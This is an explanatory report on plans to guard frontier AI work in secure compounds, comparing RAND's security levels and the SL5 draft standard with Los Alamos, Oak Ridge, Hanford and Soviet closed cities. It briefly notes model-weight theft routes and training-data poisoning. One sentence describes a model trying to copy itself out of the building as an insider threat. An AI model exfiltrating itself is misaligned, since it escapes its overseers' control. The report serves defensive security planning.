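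MAGIC would have an advantage in recruitment because nobody could legally do this work anywhere else. The Defense Production Act might give an American project a similar monopoly, though Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a centralised project could damage national security if its managers were careless about safety or preventing theft. MAGIC would be more selective in hiring, since it would consider international representation and conflicts of interest as well as talent.

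Hausenloy and colleagues describe one of the most secure facilities on Earth, but say it would be "unnecessary to physically relocate researchers to a single site", because they can work remotely. They would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, although this would somewhat weaken security and control. Remote work is hard to reconcile with the air gap, because a researcher in London could use an isolated computer in Singapore only if the isolated network also reached a guarded office in London. MAGIC would then be a set of SCIFs joined by the kind of long-distance links that the Harris brothers' specialists distrust.

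Miotti's *Taking control* (2025), aimed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, repeats the MAGIC proposal. Miotti keeps the closed-off facilities, the isolated network and the clearances, and adds emergency systems for halting AI development elsewhere. The institution would "house" leading scientists from every member country, but Miotti doesn't specify whether they would live or only work there.

### A closed AI zone in fiction

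*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a month-by-month story published by the AI Futures Project about a race to superintelligence between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In the story, China starts merging its AI companies' research in mid-2026 and builds a Centralized Development Zone at Tianwan, a real nuclear power plant. The zone has an enormous data centre and "highly secure living and office spaces", where the country's best researchers will eventually move. It holds 10% of the world's AI computing power.

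By February 2027 in the story, the zone has the equivalent of two million H100 chips and about 40% of China's AI computing. It is air-gapped, and American cyberattacks do it no serious damage. That outcome is invented, so it is not evidence that a real zone would withstand attack. The nearest real case in these plans comes from Harris and Harris, who cite reports that DeepSeek made certain employees hand in their passports. This restricts the employees' travel but does not move them into a compound.

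OpenBrain, the American company in the story, does not build a compound. Only 200 researchers among its roughly 3,000 staff, along with 50 government officials, know the full abilities of its newest model. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues call this group a silo, but membership depends on what people know, and the researchers still work for the company. After China steals the model, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The president's advisers persuade him not to nationalise the company, and by May 2027 the researchers have still not relocated. The silo is close in size to Aschenbrenner's core team. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both used to work at OpenAI, so their estimates may reflect the same experience.

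OpenBrain has data centres across the country, connected by fibre. Cutting every fast connection would be the simplest way to protect the weights, but the data centres need to exchange weights during training, so its engineers keep the important links and add monitoring and another layer of encryption. The fictional Chinese zone avoids much of this problem by putting its computers in one place. It also belongs to a government that can order researchers to move, a power no American plan assumes outright.

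### The plans compared

The plans cover buildings and computers in more detail than the people who would work there. None specifies how long workers would stay, and none of the real proposals specifies whether their families would come. In the table, "unsaid" means that a plan doesn't answer the question.

| Plan | Who or what moves | Where to | How many people | How isolated | For how long | Who is in charge |
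|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness (prediction, 2024) | The core research team; whether the computing joins them is unsaid | A "secure location"; site unsaid | A few hundred researchers; support staff and families unsaid | SCIF, extreme vetting, constant monitoring, less freedom to leave | Unsaid | The government, probably through contracts or a joint venture |
| Harris and Harris (2025) | Research staff and new data centres | Greenfield sites far from cities; exact sites unsaid | Unsaid | Shielded buildings, monitored staff, inspected devices; housing unsaid | Unsaid | Probably the Energy Department as supervisor, with companies doing the work |
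| Foundation for American Innovation (2023) | The riskiest training and tests; relocation of staff unsaid | Government-owned data centres; sites unsaid | Unsaid | Air gap; rules for staff outside work unsaid | Unsaid | A compulsory joint venture under a civilian agency |
| Hausenloy and colleagues (2023) | All advanced AI development; relocating researchers "unnecessary" | One neutral site, such as Singapore, or fewer than ten laboratories | Unsaid | Air gap, compartmentalisation, lifestyle monitoring | Unsaid; limits on later jobs | The countries that sign the treaty |
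| Kokotajlo and colleagues (fiction, China) | The best researchers and most new chips | Tianwan nuclear power plant | Unsaid | Air gap, internal silos, secure housing | Unsaid | The Chinese state, working through DeepCent |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues (fiction, United States) | Nobody by May 2027 in the story | The company's existing sites | 200 researchers and 50 officials in the silo | Restricted knowledge, monitored and encrypted links | Unsaid | OpenBrain, under a Defense Department contract |

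## What would the fence protect, and how much of the work needs it?

The plans differ on who should move partly because they are meant to protect different things. A frontier laboratory has at least four assets that a foreign state might steal or wreck: the model weights, the algorithmic secrets, the hardware, and the operating data centre. A fence protects some of these well and others hardly at all. The right amount of protection also depends on the attacker, which RAND's security levels help to specify.

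### Five levels of attacker

RAND's 2024 report, led by Sella Nevo, defines each security level by the strongest attacker it should stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 ways to attack model weights. The researchers estimated which attackers could carry out each one. The table gives the attackers' approximate resources, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce them.

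| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders with fewer resources but better access | Ten | Several months | Up to $1 million |
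| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but they give only a handful of targets top priority. RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5, the top level. It says a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" the attackers that level is designed for, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations it faces. A site that fully met SL5 might therefore still have its model weights stolen.

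Harris and Harris list some of SL5's requirements. The weights must be kept on a completely isolated network, staff must inspect devices rigorously and often, and engineers must disable most communication in the hardware itself. Key components need formal verification, a mathematical proof that they behave as specified. A former Mossad cyber operative told the brothers that all this would be "really hard".

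Nevo thinks a government project needs SL5 only if it matters enough that it has to withstand a rival state's top-priority operations. AI Frontiers first reported him as saying that every government project would need it, then published a correction. An American race to superintelligence would presumably need SL5, but a scientific platform like the Genesis Mission might not.

### How far the laboratories are from SL5

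In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated the frontier companies' security at roughly SL3, a level on RAND's scale that should stop ten skilled criminals with a million dollars, but not a determined intelligence agency. This rating is consistent with the Harris brothers' claim that China has penetrated the laboratories, but doesn't prove it.

The companies' public promises, as of 2025, were lower still. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for the Institute for Progress (IFP) think tank, reported that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo blames incentives more than carelessness. A company bears only a fraction of the harm if a hostile state steals or corrupts its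 model, and it falls behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they don't.

Nevo therefore wants the government to pay for a national effort over two or three years. IFP's version starts with a study of whether existing sites could be upgraded, because he thinks no facility can currently make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states. Next would come small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. They could also take in a model in an emergency, if its developers discovered after training that they had to secure it. Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them through partnerships, as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories. These would be guarded government compounds, but only vetted people needed to run them could enter.

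The private effort is the SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft standard that would allow an office in San Francisco. In *Security* (2025), a talk that May, its co-leader Lisa Thiergart described a group of around 40 people. By March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues had a technical group of 100, including security engineers from the frontier laboratories. They want laboratories to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to switch it on within six months of a decision to do so. Thiergart's team is also building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with the laboratories, according to MATS, a research training programme where she mentors. Security chiefs and engineers from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft standard, but according to its acknowledgements, this doesn't imply endorsement.

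The draft is intended mainly for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, when its models would be most worth stealing. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, laboratories will probably reach that point before they reach SL5 unless something changes. Until they reached SL5, they would be keeping their most valuable models in buildings that cannot protect them.

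### Model weights

A thief can take model weights by copying them over a network, carrying them out on a storage device, or intercepting them between sites. An air gap protects against network copying, guards and searches against physical removal, and encryption against interception. A remote location adds little protection, since a networked file is as easy to copy from Nevada as from San Francisco. The remaining danger is an insider whose job gives them access. Vetting helps, as does requiring two people to approve any sensitive operation. The National Security Agency adopted such a rule after Edward Snowden's leaks, according to AI Frontiers.

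Thiergart and colleagues add a second barrier inside the air gap, called a Weight Enclave. It holds the weights, the chips that need to read them, and as little else as possible. Hardware at its boundary limits how fast data can leave, which works because the weights are so large. If they fill one terabyte and the limit is 10 kilobytes a second, copying them out would take about three years, even if nobody noticed. The same connection could carry roughly 1,700 words of English a second, which is plenty for a room full of people but not much for thousands of automated researchers. A laboratory that relied on such researchers would have to raise the limit or keep more of their work inside the enclave.

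Each enclave must also fit in a single facility, which limits where the chips can go, and staff must carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. They list as an open question whether any long-distance link can withstand attack by a capable state, even with two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series.

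A site that protected only the weights could hold an enormous number of chips with a fairly small staff. Researchers could send in code from elsewhere on the isolated network, wait for it to be tested and approved, and get the results back. They couldn't write and run code there interactively, which would annoy many of them, but they wouldn't have to live nearby.

### Signals through the walls

Distance should help most with emissions security, which guards against the signals computers leak, because signals weaken as they travel. But the draft standard relies mainly on construction. It calls for radio shielding around the whole secure area and filtered power supplies, so that an eavesdropper learns nothing from the electricity lines. Computers in a Weight Enclave also go in shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

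In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. To get the same reduction as shielding from distance alone, an eavesdropper would have to be 100,000 times further away. The comparison is rough because real shields leak around doors and cables, and the open-space rule fails close to the source. But it suggests that emissions are a much better reason to build a new facility than to put it in the countryside. Harris and Harris have other reasons for wanting empty land.

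Similar measures protect conversations. The draft bans windows unless safety codes require them, specifies walls that block sound, and keeps wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls out of the secure areas. A spy in the office next door would hear much less, but researchers would probably dislike working under these rules.

Specialists disagree about whether shielding and soundproofing are worth the money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in and around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted the need for these measures, while those from the intelligence world mostly thought them essential for defending against states. The intelligence specialists may know of attacks they cannot discuss, which makes it hard for anyone else to settle the argument.

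### Hardware, and the data it processes

An attacker can tamper with a chip or an electrical transformer at the factory or in transit. Guards and distance don't help, because the part arrives as an ordinary delivery and is let in. An air gap can stop a compromised part from sending data out over the internet, but the part might still fail on command or leak data in some other way. Vetting helps only if it extends to suppliers.

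There are few suppliers, and they are often vulnerable. Harris and Harris report that one Taiwanese company makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor servers and have privileged access to them. They also report that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese components. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control every step from the mine to final installation. Harris and Harris expect that moving the critical supply chains to America or its allies would take years, and they accept that a project in a race cannot wait for perfect security.

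Thiergart and colleagues ask for more achievable measures, including inspections, a range of suppliers where possible, and tests on a sample of AI chips before a laboratory accepts delivery. They also want chips that keep data encrypted until it is used in computation, so that a compromised server cannot read the weights. Nvidia's Blackwell chips only partly do this, and commercial chipmakers don't claim that their chips resist physical attack. Laboratories have to request these features while the chips are being designed, so if a president announced a closed site tomorrow, it would have to use chips without them.

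Training data poses much the same problem, because somebody can corrupt a model by planting material in the data, without breaking into the building. The draft proposes holding all outside data in a separate area for screening. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no known method reliably catches a sophisticated attacker, and that a real solution needs a research breakthrough.

### The data centre as a target

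Guards and empty land are most useful against physical sabotage. An air gap helps against remote sabotage, and vetting helps against a malicious electrician. Sabotage can cause lasting damage because many critical components have waiting lists of several years, according to Harris and Harris.

The brothers want to make sabotage difficult enough that the United States could tell who was responsible and threaten to retaliate. That goal is more realistic than stopping every attack, and it is one reason to involve the government, since a cloud company has no military force to back such a threat.

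The weights are easiest to guard in one building, and the enclave rules favor putting the training chips in one too. But this gives a saboteur a single target. Spreading the machines across several sites would make the project harder to stop but the weights harder to protect, so a planner has to decide whether theft or sabotage would be worse.

### Ideas

Algorithmic secrets are valuable to a rival that already has chips and engineers, as China does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth of new methods could reach the same performance with about a third of the computing power it would otherwise need.

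The limit on outgoing data that protects the weights is almost useless for protecting methods. A method that fits in a kilobyte of text would pass through the 10-kilobyte-per-second connection in a tenth of a second. Someone could also memorize it and walk out past any guard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways of stealing methods, six of them specific to ideas, such as reading a colleague's screen or drawing an expert into conversation. Their experts worried most about human spying and careless talk. They also thought that some weaknesses, including former employees, were ones even an amateur could exploit.

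This puts most of the burden on vetting and on limiting what each person knows. RAND's 2026 report sets out five levels for ideas, matched to the same five attackers as the levels for weights. The restrictions tighten quickly near the top:

- At the third level, a company divides its secrets into formal compartments, monitors staff for unusual behaviour, and bans personal devices for research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that ordinary companies could probably manage this.
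- At the fourth, researchers report their relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and work remotely only from approved fixed places. They also have to take holidays, so that irregularities come to light while they are away.
- At the fifth, remote work ends, travel restrictions apply, and nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The measures include "onsite living quarters".

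The last item makes a private company's security plan surprisingly similar to Los Alamos's. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its methods.

Some methods may not justify confining researchers to a compound. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some give an advantage for only a few weeks before others discover them or something better replaces them, while others stay valuable for years. Outsiders can also work out some methods from a released product. Former employees already know others, so a closed site would mainly protect ideas that researchers had after it opened.

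### Ten minutes of talk, or terabytes of weights

The main disagreement about who belongs behind the fence is between Nevo and the brothers Harris and Harris, who are addressing different risks. The brothers are concerned about leaked ideas, so they would enclose the researchers because of what they could give away in ten minutes of talk. Nevo is concerned about the weights, and would confine only the small groups that work directly with the full weights. Nevo told AI Frontiers that putting a whole laboratory in a SCIF was "very, very far" from the actual proposal.

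Both can be right, because a researcher who never touches the weights may still know how to train the next model, while a technician who looks after the weights may not know how they were trained. Nevo himself co-authored the 2026 report that lists living quarters among the measures for protecting ideas at the highest level.

To protect only the weights, the government would have to enclose the chips, the people who run them, guards, and maintenance staff. Nobody has published a headcount of this group. Most researchers could work in a secure office in their current city and go home in the evening.

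Even this might affect more people than Nevo's "small groups" suggests. Under the draft standard, anyone entering a secure area needs an escort unless they hold the highest of five vetting levels, the one for people who look after the weights. The secure areas include the San Francisco office as well as the enclaves. Read literally, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues would require every researcher in that office to pass the strictest vetting or have an escort all day. That could put a large part of the research staff through the strictest checks, though this may be a drafting problem that a later version fixes.

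If the government also wanted to protect ideas against the most capable states, the site would have to hold everyone who knew an important method. That could be most of the technical staff, since many methods are useless unless the company shares them widely with its engineers. Dividing the secrets among groups of staff doesn't shrink this number much. Suppose a laboratory puts 1,000 researchers into 20 compartments of 50 people, each with an equal share of the secrets. A spy in one compartment can reveal only a twentieth of the secrets, but all 1,000 researchers still know something that needs protection. Researchers also need to combine ideas from different areas, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a particular difficulty for AI.

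Aschenbrenner's few hundred researchers could be enough for a site that protects the weights. That number would be enough to protect current methods only if few people outside the group knew those methods, which is unlikely at a large laboratory today. If AI systems take over most of the research, as he predicts, fewer people would need to know the methods, but the AI systems would have access to them. Thiergart and colleagues already count a model that tries to copy itself out of the building as a kind of insider threat.

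## How were the nuclear closed cities built and run?

Los Alamos is probably the closed city most people have in mind when they call for a Manhattan Project for AI. Chris Wright gave his "Manhattan Project 2" speech there, on the front lawn of the house where J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime laboratory's director, had lived, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project 2 is launched*. But Los Alamos was the smallest of the three main American sites. Its scientists designed and assembled the bombs, and several thousand people lived there, many of them soldiers or children. Most of the workforce was at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the industrial sites that made the uranium and plutonium. The Soviet Union later divided the work similarly, between design centres such as Arzamas-16 and plutonium cities such as Chelyabinsk-40, now called Ozersk.

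### Why the towns were remote

Secrecy was the main reason for putting a laboratory in the mountains of New Mexico. Edith Truslow, who served at the site as an Army lieutenant, writes in Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973) that isolation was perhaps the first requirement. The Army also wanted room to test explosives, a climate that allowed outdoor work in winter, and a safe distance from the coast in case of attack. It kept the site's purpose so secret that the office surveying one candidate, Jemez Springs, made no recommendation because it didn't know what the land was for.

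General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, chose the Los Alamos Ranch School, on a mesa, as a site. The first arrivals could live in the school's buildings, and the government already owned most of the land. The nearest town was about 16 miles away, and the mesa made the entrance easy to control. According to the National WWII Museum, Oppenheimer also hoped the beautiful surroundings would inspire the scientists. But the site was hard to reach. The shorter road from Santa Fe crossed a single-lane bridge designed for ten-ton loads, and heavy rain could close it.

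Electricity mattered as much as secrecy in the choice of Oak Ridge. According to HowStuffWorks' *Oak Ridge, Tennessee*, officials ruled out a site near Chicago because they didn't know how dangerous the work would be and enemy agents could blend in more easily near a big city. Rural east Tennessee had few people and plenty of power from the Tennessee Valley Authority's dams. Nearby Knoxville, a city of 111,000, was also part of the appeal, according to Voices of the Manhattan Project. The planners put the plants in valleys away from the town, partly to contain any explosion.

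Hanford had to be remote mainly because plutonium production was dangerous. The Army and DuPont wanted at least 190 square miles of land, 20 miles from any large town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hanford, WA*. They also needed 25,000 gallons of water a minute and 100,000 kilowatts of electricity. The AI project that Berg and Ho imagine would draw 74 times as much power. Scientists warned that staff could not safely live within ten miles of the production plants, so the engineers put the permanent town, Richland, about 25 miles from the main process areas, according to the Department of Energy's *Richland Town Site*.

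Hanford is a poor precedent for moving AI researchers to a remote desert site, because a data centre needs electricity and often water but doesn't expose its neighbours to radiation. Los Alamos is a better precedent.

The government forced about 3,000 people off their farms at Oak Ridge, often with a few weeks' notice and little compensation, according to the National Park Service. It also bought Richland and the old village of Hanford and evicted the residents.

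### One laboratory and two industrial sites

Planners at all three sites underestimated how many people would live there. At Los Alamos they expected no more than 150 scientists, with their families and some troops to look after them, according to an anonymous 1954 account in *Notes on Los Alamos* (Meade, 2017). Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory estimates that the town had 5,675 people by the end of 1944 and about 8,200 in 1945. The National Park Service puts the 1945 figure at 6,000. The true number is uncertain because the Army kept the population secret and did not attempt an official census until April 1946.

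This growth should worry anyone planning a compound for a few hundred AI researchers. Some of it came from the bomb work, which needed far more people than expected, but an isolated town also needs cooks, teachers, drivers, plumbers and guards. The military police detachment started with 196 enlisted men and later had an authorised strength of 486, more than three times the number of scientists in the original plan. By March 1945 the Army also employed about 1,700 civilians there, in addition to the laboratory's staff.

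Many residents did not work at the laboratory. In June 1944 an Army doctor asked Groves for more hospital beds. The hospital had squeezed 24 beds into a space for 19. The doctor reported that about half the population was military and a sixth were children, and that a third of the children were under two. Roughly a fifth of the married women were pregnant. He also warned that "intellectuals", under the strain of moving and high-pressure work, would seek more medical care than the average person.

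Oak Ridge mainly enriched uranium, increasing the share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. It also had an experimental reactor that made small amounts of plutonium. WBIR (2024), a local television station, reports that the site took around 60% of the Manhattan Project's $2 billion. Planners expected 13,000 residents but got more than 75,000, and the Army could hardly build houses fast enough. Gawne, writing for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes a patchwork of prefabricated houses, dormitories, trailers and "victory cottages", where five workers slept around a coal stove.

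Building Hanford took even more people. Workers put up three reactors, three huge chemical plants and a uranium fuel factory. The National Park Service says the Army and DuPont recruited nearly 100,000 workers between 1943 and 1945. Nearly 50,000 of them lived in the construction camp in late 1944, almost nine times the population of Los Alamos.

Richland housed the people who would run the plants. Planners first expected 6,500 residents, then raised the figure to 17,500, and the population peaked at 15,401 in the spring of 1945. An AI compound might also need a large temporary workforce to build the data centre and a much smaller one to operate it.

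### Who ran the towns

At Los Alamos, an Army officer commanded the post and the University of California ran the laboratory under contract. Groves had wanted the scientists in uniform too. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Oppenheimer did not much mind, but many of the scientists he was trying to recruit did. Groves backed down but reserved the right to militarise the laboratory later.

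Residents had a town council from August 1943, with six members elected for six-month terms. It discussed shop hours, traffic, dogs and how to assign housing. Its recommendations helped get residents a self-service laundry, a children's play area and lower rents on small apartments. But the council was only advisory, and the Army and the laboratory made the decisions.

Housing was a sensitive subject because it was scarce. A senator asked the War Department about complaints that the project discriminated against employees of Spanish ancestry. The Army's investigators found that officials had moved several families of janitors and carpenters into new low-cost housing to free their old homes for university professionals. The investigators denied that this was racial discrimination, because families of both Anglo and Spanish ancestry had moved and many more Anglo employees had to live outside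 and commute as far as 50 miles. Although the Army was investigating itself, its account shows that professionals got better treatment.

Los Alamos was never completely sealed. The Army ran free buses to bring in labourers, mechanics and maids because it could not otherwise get enough help. About 60 Native American women and girls came in each day to clean houses, so that residents' wives could take jobs on the project and scientists could save time. An AI compound with too little housing would also need commuters, and guards would have to check each one at the gate.

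The Army had its headquarters for the whole project at Oak Ridge, but it left much of the town's management to a contractor. Rare Historical Photos identifies the contractor as the Roane-Anderson Company, which handled housing and public transport. The fenced town was segregated, like the rest of Tennessee.

Richland had no formal local government, so DuPont ran the town itself, including its utilities, streets, rubbish collection, fire brigade and police. The Department of Energy considers Richland the closest of the three to an ordinary American company town. *Growing Up in Richland* reports that DuPont let only permanent white-collar employees live there, and describes an idyllic childhood for the families it admitted. None of the American plans for AI specifies who would do the jobs DuPont did in Richland.

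### Passes, letters and conversation

Los Alamos had the strictest rules of the three. One fence surrounded the Technical Area, where the scientists worked, and another surrounded the whole community. Everyone needed a pass, and coloured badges showed which areas a person could enter. Soldiers on horseback patrolled the outer boundaries. The Technical Area's fence had an intruder alarm, but a strong wind could set it off, and the Army stopped using the alarm in January 1945.

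According to the Department of Energy, Los Alamos residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies until the autumn of 1944. After that they could make trips nearby, but not to Santa Fe or Albuquerque. Los Alamos National Laboratory instead describes a ban on travelling more than 100 miles. The rules may have changed over time or varied between people. The laboratory also says that staff could have no personal contact with relatives and had to report any chance meeting with a friend in detail.

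The Army barred employees' families from living in Santa Fe or any other town within 40 miles, so they had little chance to avoid these rules. Friends and relatives could not visit until the war ended.

Mail censorship at Los Alamos began partly because of a rumour. In 1943 residents suspected that the Army was secretly reading their letters, perhaps because somebody had opened a few by mistake. Groves ordered an investigation, which found no secret censorship. But once the issue had come up, he and Oppenheimer decided that censorship would be a good idea, and it started that December. Residents had to post their letters unsealed so that censors could read them, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Security staff also monitored some long-distance calls, and officials listed a Santa Fe post office box as the place of birth on birth certificates.

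Scientists inside the laboratory could talk fairly freely. Project policy was to give each employee all the information needed to do the job well and quickly. Oppenheimer went further and held a weekly colloquium where scientists discussed the work as a whole. Groves complained that they discussed too much, so the two men compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Scientists were sometimes careless with documents, and night patrols confiscated about thirty a week that people had forgotten to lock up.

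Oak Ridge shows how much easier it is to keep secrets from factory workers. HistoryNet quotes a former worker, Wilcox, whose supervisors told him that he would be working on uranium and must never say the word again. Most of his colleagues knew even less, and many of the 75,000 people at the site had never heard of uranium until the United States bombed Hiroshima.

A plant operator can watch a dial without knowing what the plant makes, but a bomb designer needs to know about the bomb to do most of the job. Compartmentalisation would likewise hinder work in an AI data centre much less than in the research office.

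Richland looked the least like a closed city. It had few soldiers and no high fence, and a casual visitor might have taken it for an ordinary wartime boomtown. Its residents worked at some of the most secret plants in the country, but the Army could leave the town open because the plants were so far from the houses. Richland is good evidence that a government can keep an important project secret without fencing in its workers' families, at least when most of the secret information stays at the workplace.

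### Arzamas-16 and Ozersk

The Soviet Union started its design laboratory in 1946 at Sarov, a small town with a former monastery about 250 miles from Moscow. The authorities first named the place Arzamas-60, but soon changed it to Arzamas-16 because they feared that "60", roughly the distance in kilometres from the town of Arzamas, would give away its location. These details come from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017).

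A secret police general ordered Ozersk built at a remote crossing of two footpaths in the woods of the southern Urals. The city made plutonium, as Hanford did, and eventually had about 100,000 residents.

Prisoners did much of the building in both cities. About 10,000 built the first settlement at Arzamas-16, and the authorities then forced most of them to settle in the far east of the country so they could not spread what they knew. At Ozersk, prisoners built a construction site, then a road, then living quarters. Officials were supposed to use only trusted prisoners, which ruled out political prisoners, Germans, Ukrainians and people from the Baltic states, but they didn't follow this rule strictly.

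Siddiqi (2021) argues in *Atomized urbanism* that the closed cities copied features of the prison camps, mainly physical isolation and deliberately obscure language. Barbed wire and guards surrounded the cities, the government left them off maps, and nobody could enter or leave without permission.

Arzamas-16 was completely cut off by 1948. The authorities did not trust typists, so scientists wrote their reports by hand, using code words for sensitive terms ("zero points" meant neutrons). Informers were everywhere, and leading scientists had bodyguards around the clock. The physicist Yakov Zeldovich advised Andrei Sakharov, who visited in 1949, that "the less you know that doesn't concern you, the better off you'll be". Scientists could discuss their work much less freely than at Oppenheimer's colloquium in Los Alamos, but the laboratory still built a bomb.

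The rules were hard on families. Russian Life (2020) describes a woman who heard nothing from her husband after his transfer to Arzamas-16, because at first he could not send letters. The couple reunited after the authorities loosened the restrictions. Residents could later get permanent passes to enter and leave, but when they travelled they had to pretend they lived in Arzamas or Nizhny Novgorod, a large city some 200 kilometres away.

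The government compensated residents with a better standard of living. Lev Altshuler, a physicist at Arzamas-16, recalled high pay for leading researchers, good supplies and families who lacked for nothing. Scientists and workers also did not have to do military service. But early Ozersk had poor housing, little basic infrastructure and a lot of alcoholism, and conditions did not improve until after Stalin's death in 1953. Residents then got new apartments, cinemas, a five-day working week and holiday resorts for nuclear workers. At one point they owned between two and twenty times as many cars and appliances as the average citizen elsewhere in the Soviet Union. The city also avoided the worst food shortages, according to Geographical.

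Residents came to see the fence as one of the benefits of living in a closed city. Konstantin, a former resident of Ozersk, remembered that as a child he thought the word "city" meant somewhere protected. At six he travelled to another city with his family, saw an old woman begging for the first time, and was shocked. But residents also faced radioactive pollution from the plutonium plant.

Communist Party committees ran most Soviet towns, but military officials oversaw Ozersk. In Arzamas-16, the population worked for the weapons institute, a warhead factory and a construction company, which also paid for the city's services. An employer that controls residents' homes, shops and schools has a lot of power over them, even without a fence. DuPont had similar power in Richland, though its employees could quit and leave.

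### When the gates opened

The American towns opened to the public within about a dozen years of the war. Oak Ridge opened in March 1949, and Los Alamos kept its town fence until 1957. The army had meant to abolish Los Alamos once the bomb was ready, but the Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947, decided to keep the laboratory permanently and built a proper town around it. An AI site built for an emergency could also easily remain in use after the emergency ended, since the government would already have spent a great deal of money on the buildings.

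Life behind the Los Alamos fence became much more normal after the war. The authorities dropped wartime travel restrictions within months of its end, and civilian guards later replaced the soldiers at the gates, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. In late 1953 everyone over 13 still needed a pass to enter, but residents could get temporary passes for guests. The town had more than 12,000 people, 14 churches, a golf course and a radio station that played two hours of classical music a day.

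The government remained the town's landlord and managed it closely. The Atomic Energy Commission decided how many shops could open and where they could go. A contractor, the Zia Company, maintained the houses. Officials usually assigned them by family size, so a childless couple normally got one bedroom. In 1949 the town cost the commission $4.4 million more to run than it earned. By 1953 it made a small surplus, after the commission raised rents towards local levels and made savings such as ending free lawn care.

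Many residents wanted their cities to stay closed. CNM's *The History of New Mexico* says that the people of Los Alamos demanded to keep their fence after many of the fences at Oak Ridge and Hanford had come down. When the government polled residents of Ozersk in 1989 and 1999, they also voted to keep their city closed, and half of the nuclear scientists said they would leave if it opened.

These preferences suggest that once a closed city is built, some residents will want to keep it closed, as much for its safe streets and good services as for national security. They don't show that outsiders would want to move in, because the people who answered had already settled there, and those who hated the restrictions had more reason to leave when they could.

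Russia has kept many of its closed cities closed. The government acknowledged 42 in 2001, and Siddiqi gives 45 for 2009 and 38 for 2019, though he attributes these changes to administrative definitions rather than events in the towns. Arzamas-16 took back its old name, Sarov, in 1995. Both Sarov and Ozersk were still closed in 2017, when Russian citizens needed special permission to visit and foreigners were banned. The ban can have exceptions, since scientists from Los Alamos and Sarov met often after the Cold War and the two places became sister cities.

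### A closed town or a guarded workplace

In 1953, Los Alamos controlled access to the town and the laboratory separately. People needed a pass to enter the town, and a "Q" clearance, the Atomic Energy Commission's clearance for secret nuclear work, to enter the Technical Area. Even with a Q clearance, they had access only to the places and information their job required. When the commission opened the town to the public in 1957, it dropped the pass requirement but kept the laboratory's controls, so researchers could continue designing nuclear weapons under guard while living in an open town.

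American weapons laboratories and the Pantex warhead plant still work this way. The government controls who enters the workplace and what they may take out or discuss. It also vets employees and can restrict some of their travel and outside contacts. But it doesn't screen visitors to their homes at a checkpoint or need to run grocery shops for them.

The United States has protected its nuclear weapons work without closed towns for most of the nuclear age, although supporters of a closed AI site can point to the wartime towns. Thiergart and colleagues' secure office in San Francisco would follow the later American model of guarding only the workplace. Aschenbrenner's "reduced freedom to leave" and the onsite living quarters in RAND's highest level of protection for ideas sound more like wartime Los Alamos. Anyone who proposes such measures has to explain why guarding the workplace would be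 enough for hydrogen bombs but not for AI. The best answer is probably that more of the value in AI lies in ideas that researchers can carry home, although bomb designers also carry ideas home.

The table compares the five places. The population figures come from different periods, so they show only the rough scale of each site.

| Site | Purpose | Population | Closed to outsiders | Controls on residents |
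|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Designing and assembling bombs | About 8,200 in 1945, by the higher estimate | 1943 to 1957 | In wartime, censored mail, restricted travel and no social visits; by 1953, mainly passes at the gate |
| Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium; experimental reactor | More than 75,000 at its wartime peak | Until March 1949 | Guarded gates and strict secrecy about work |
| Hanford and Richland | Making plutonium | Nearly 50,000 in the construction camp in late 1944; 15,401 in Richland in 1945 | Guarded plants, but no high fence around Richland | Homes for approved employees; DuPont ran the town |
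| Arzamas-16 (Sarov) | Designing and building bombs | Just under 100,000 in recent years | From the late 1940s; still closed in 2017 | Passes, informers and cover stories; at first, no letters for some residents |
| Chelyabinsk-40 (Ozersk) | Making plutonium | Eventually about 100,000 | From the late 1940s; still closed in 2017 | Fences, guards and permission to enter or leave; military oversight of the city |

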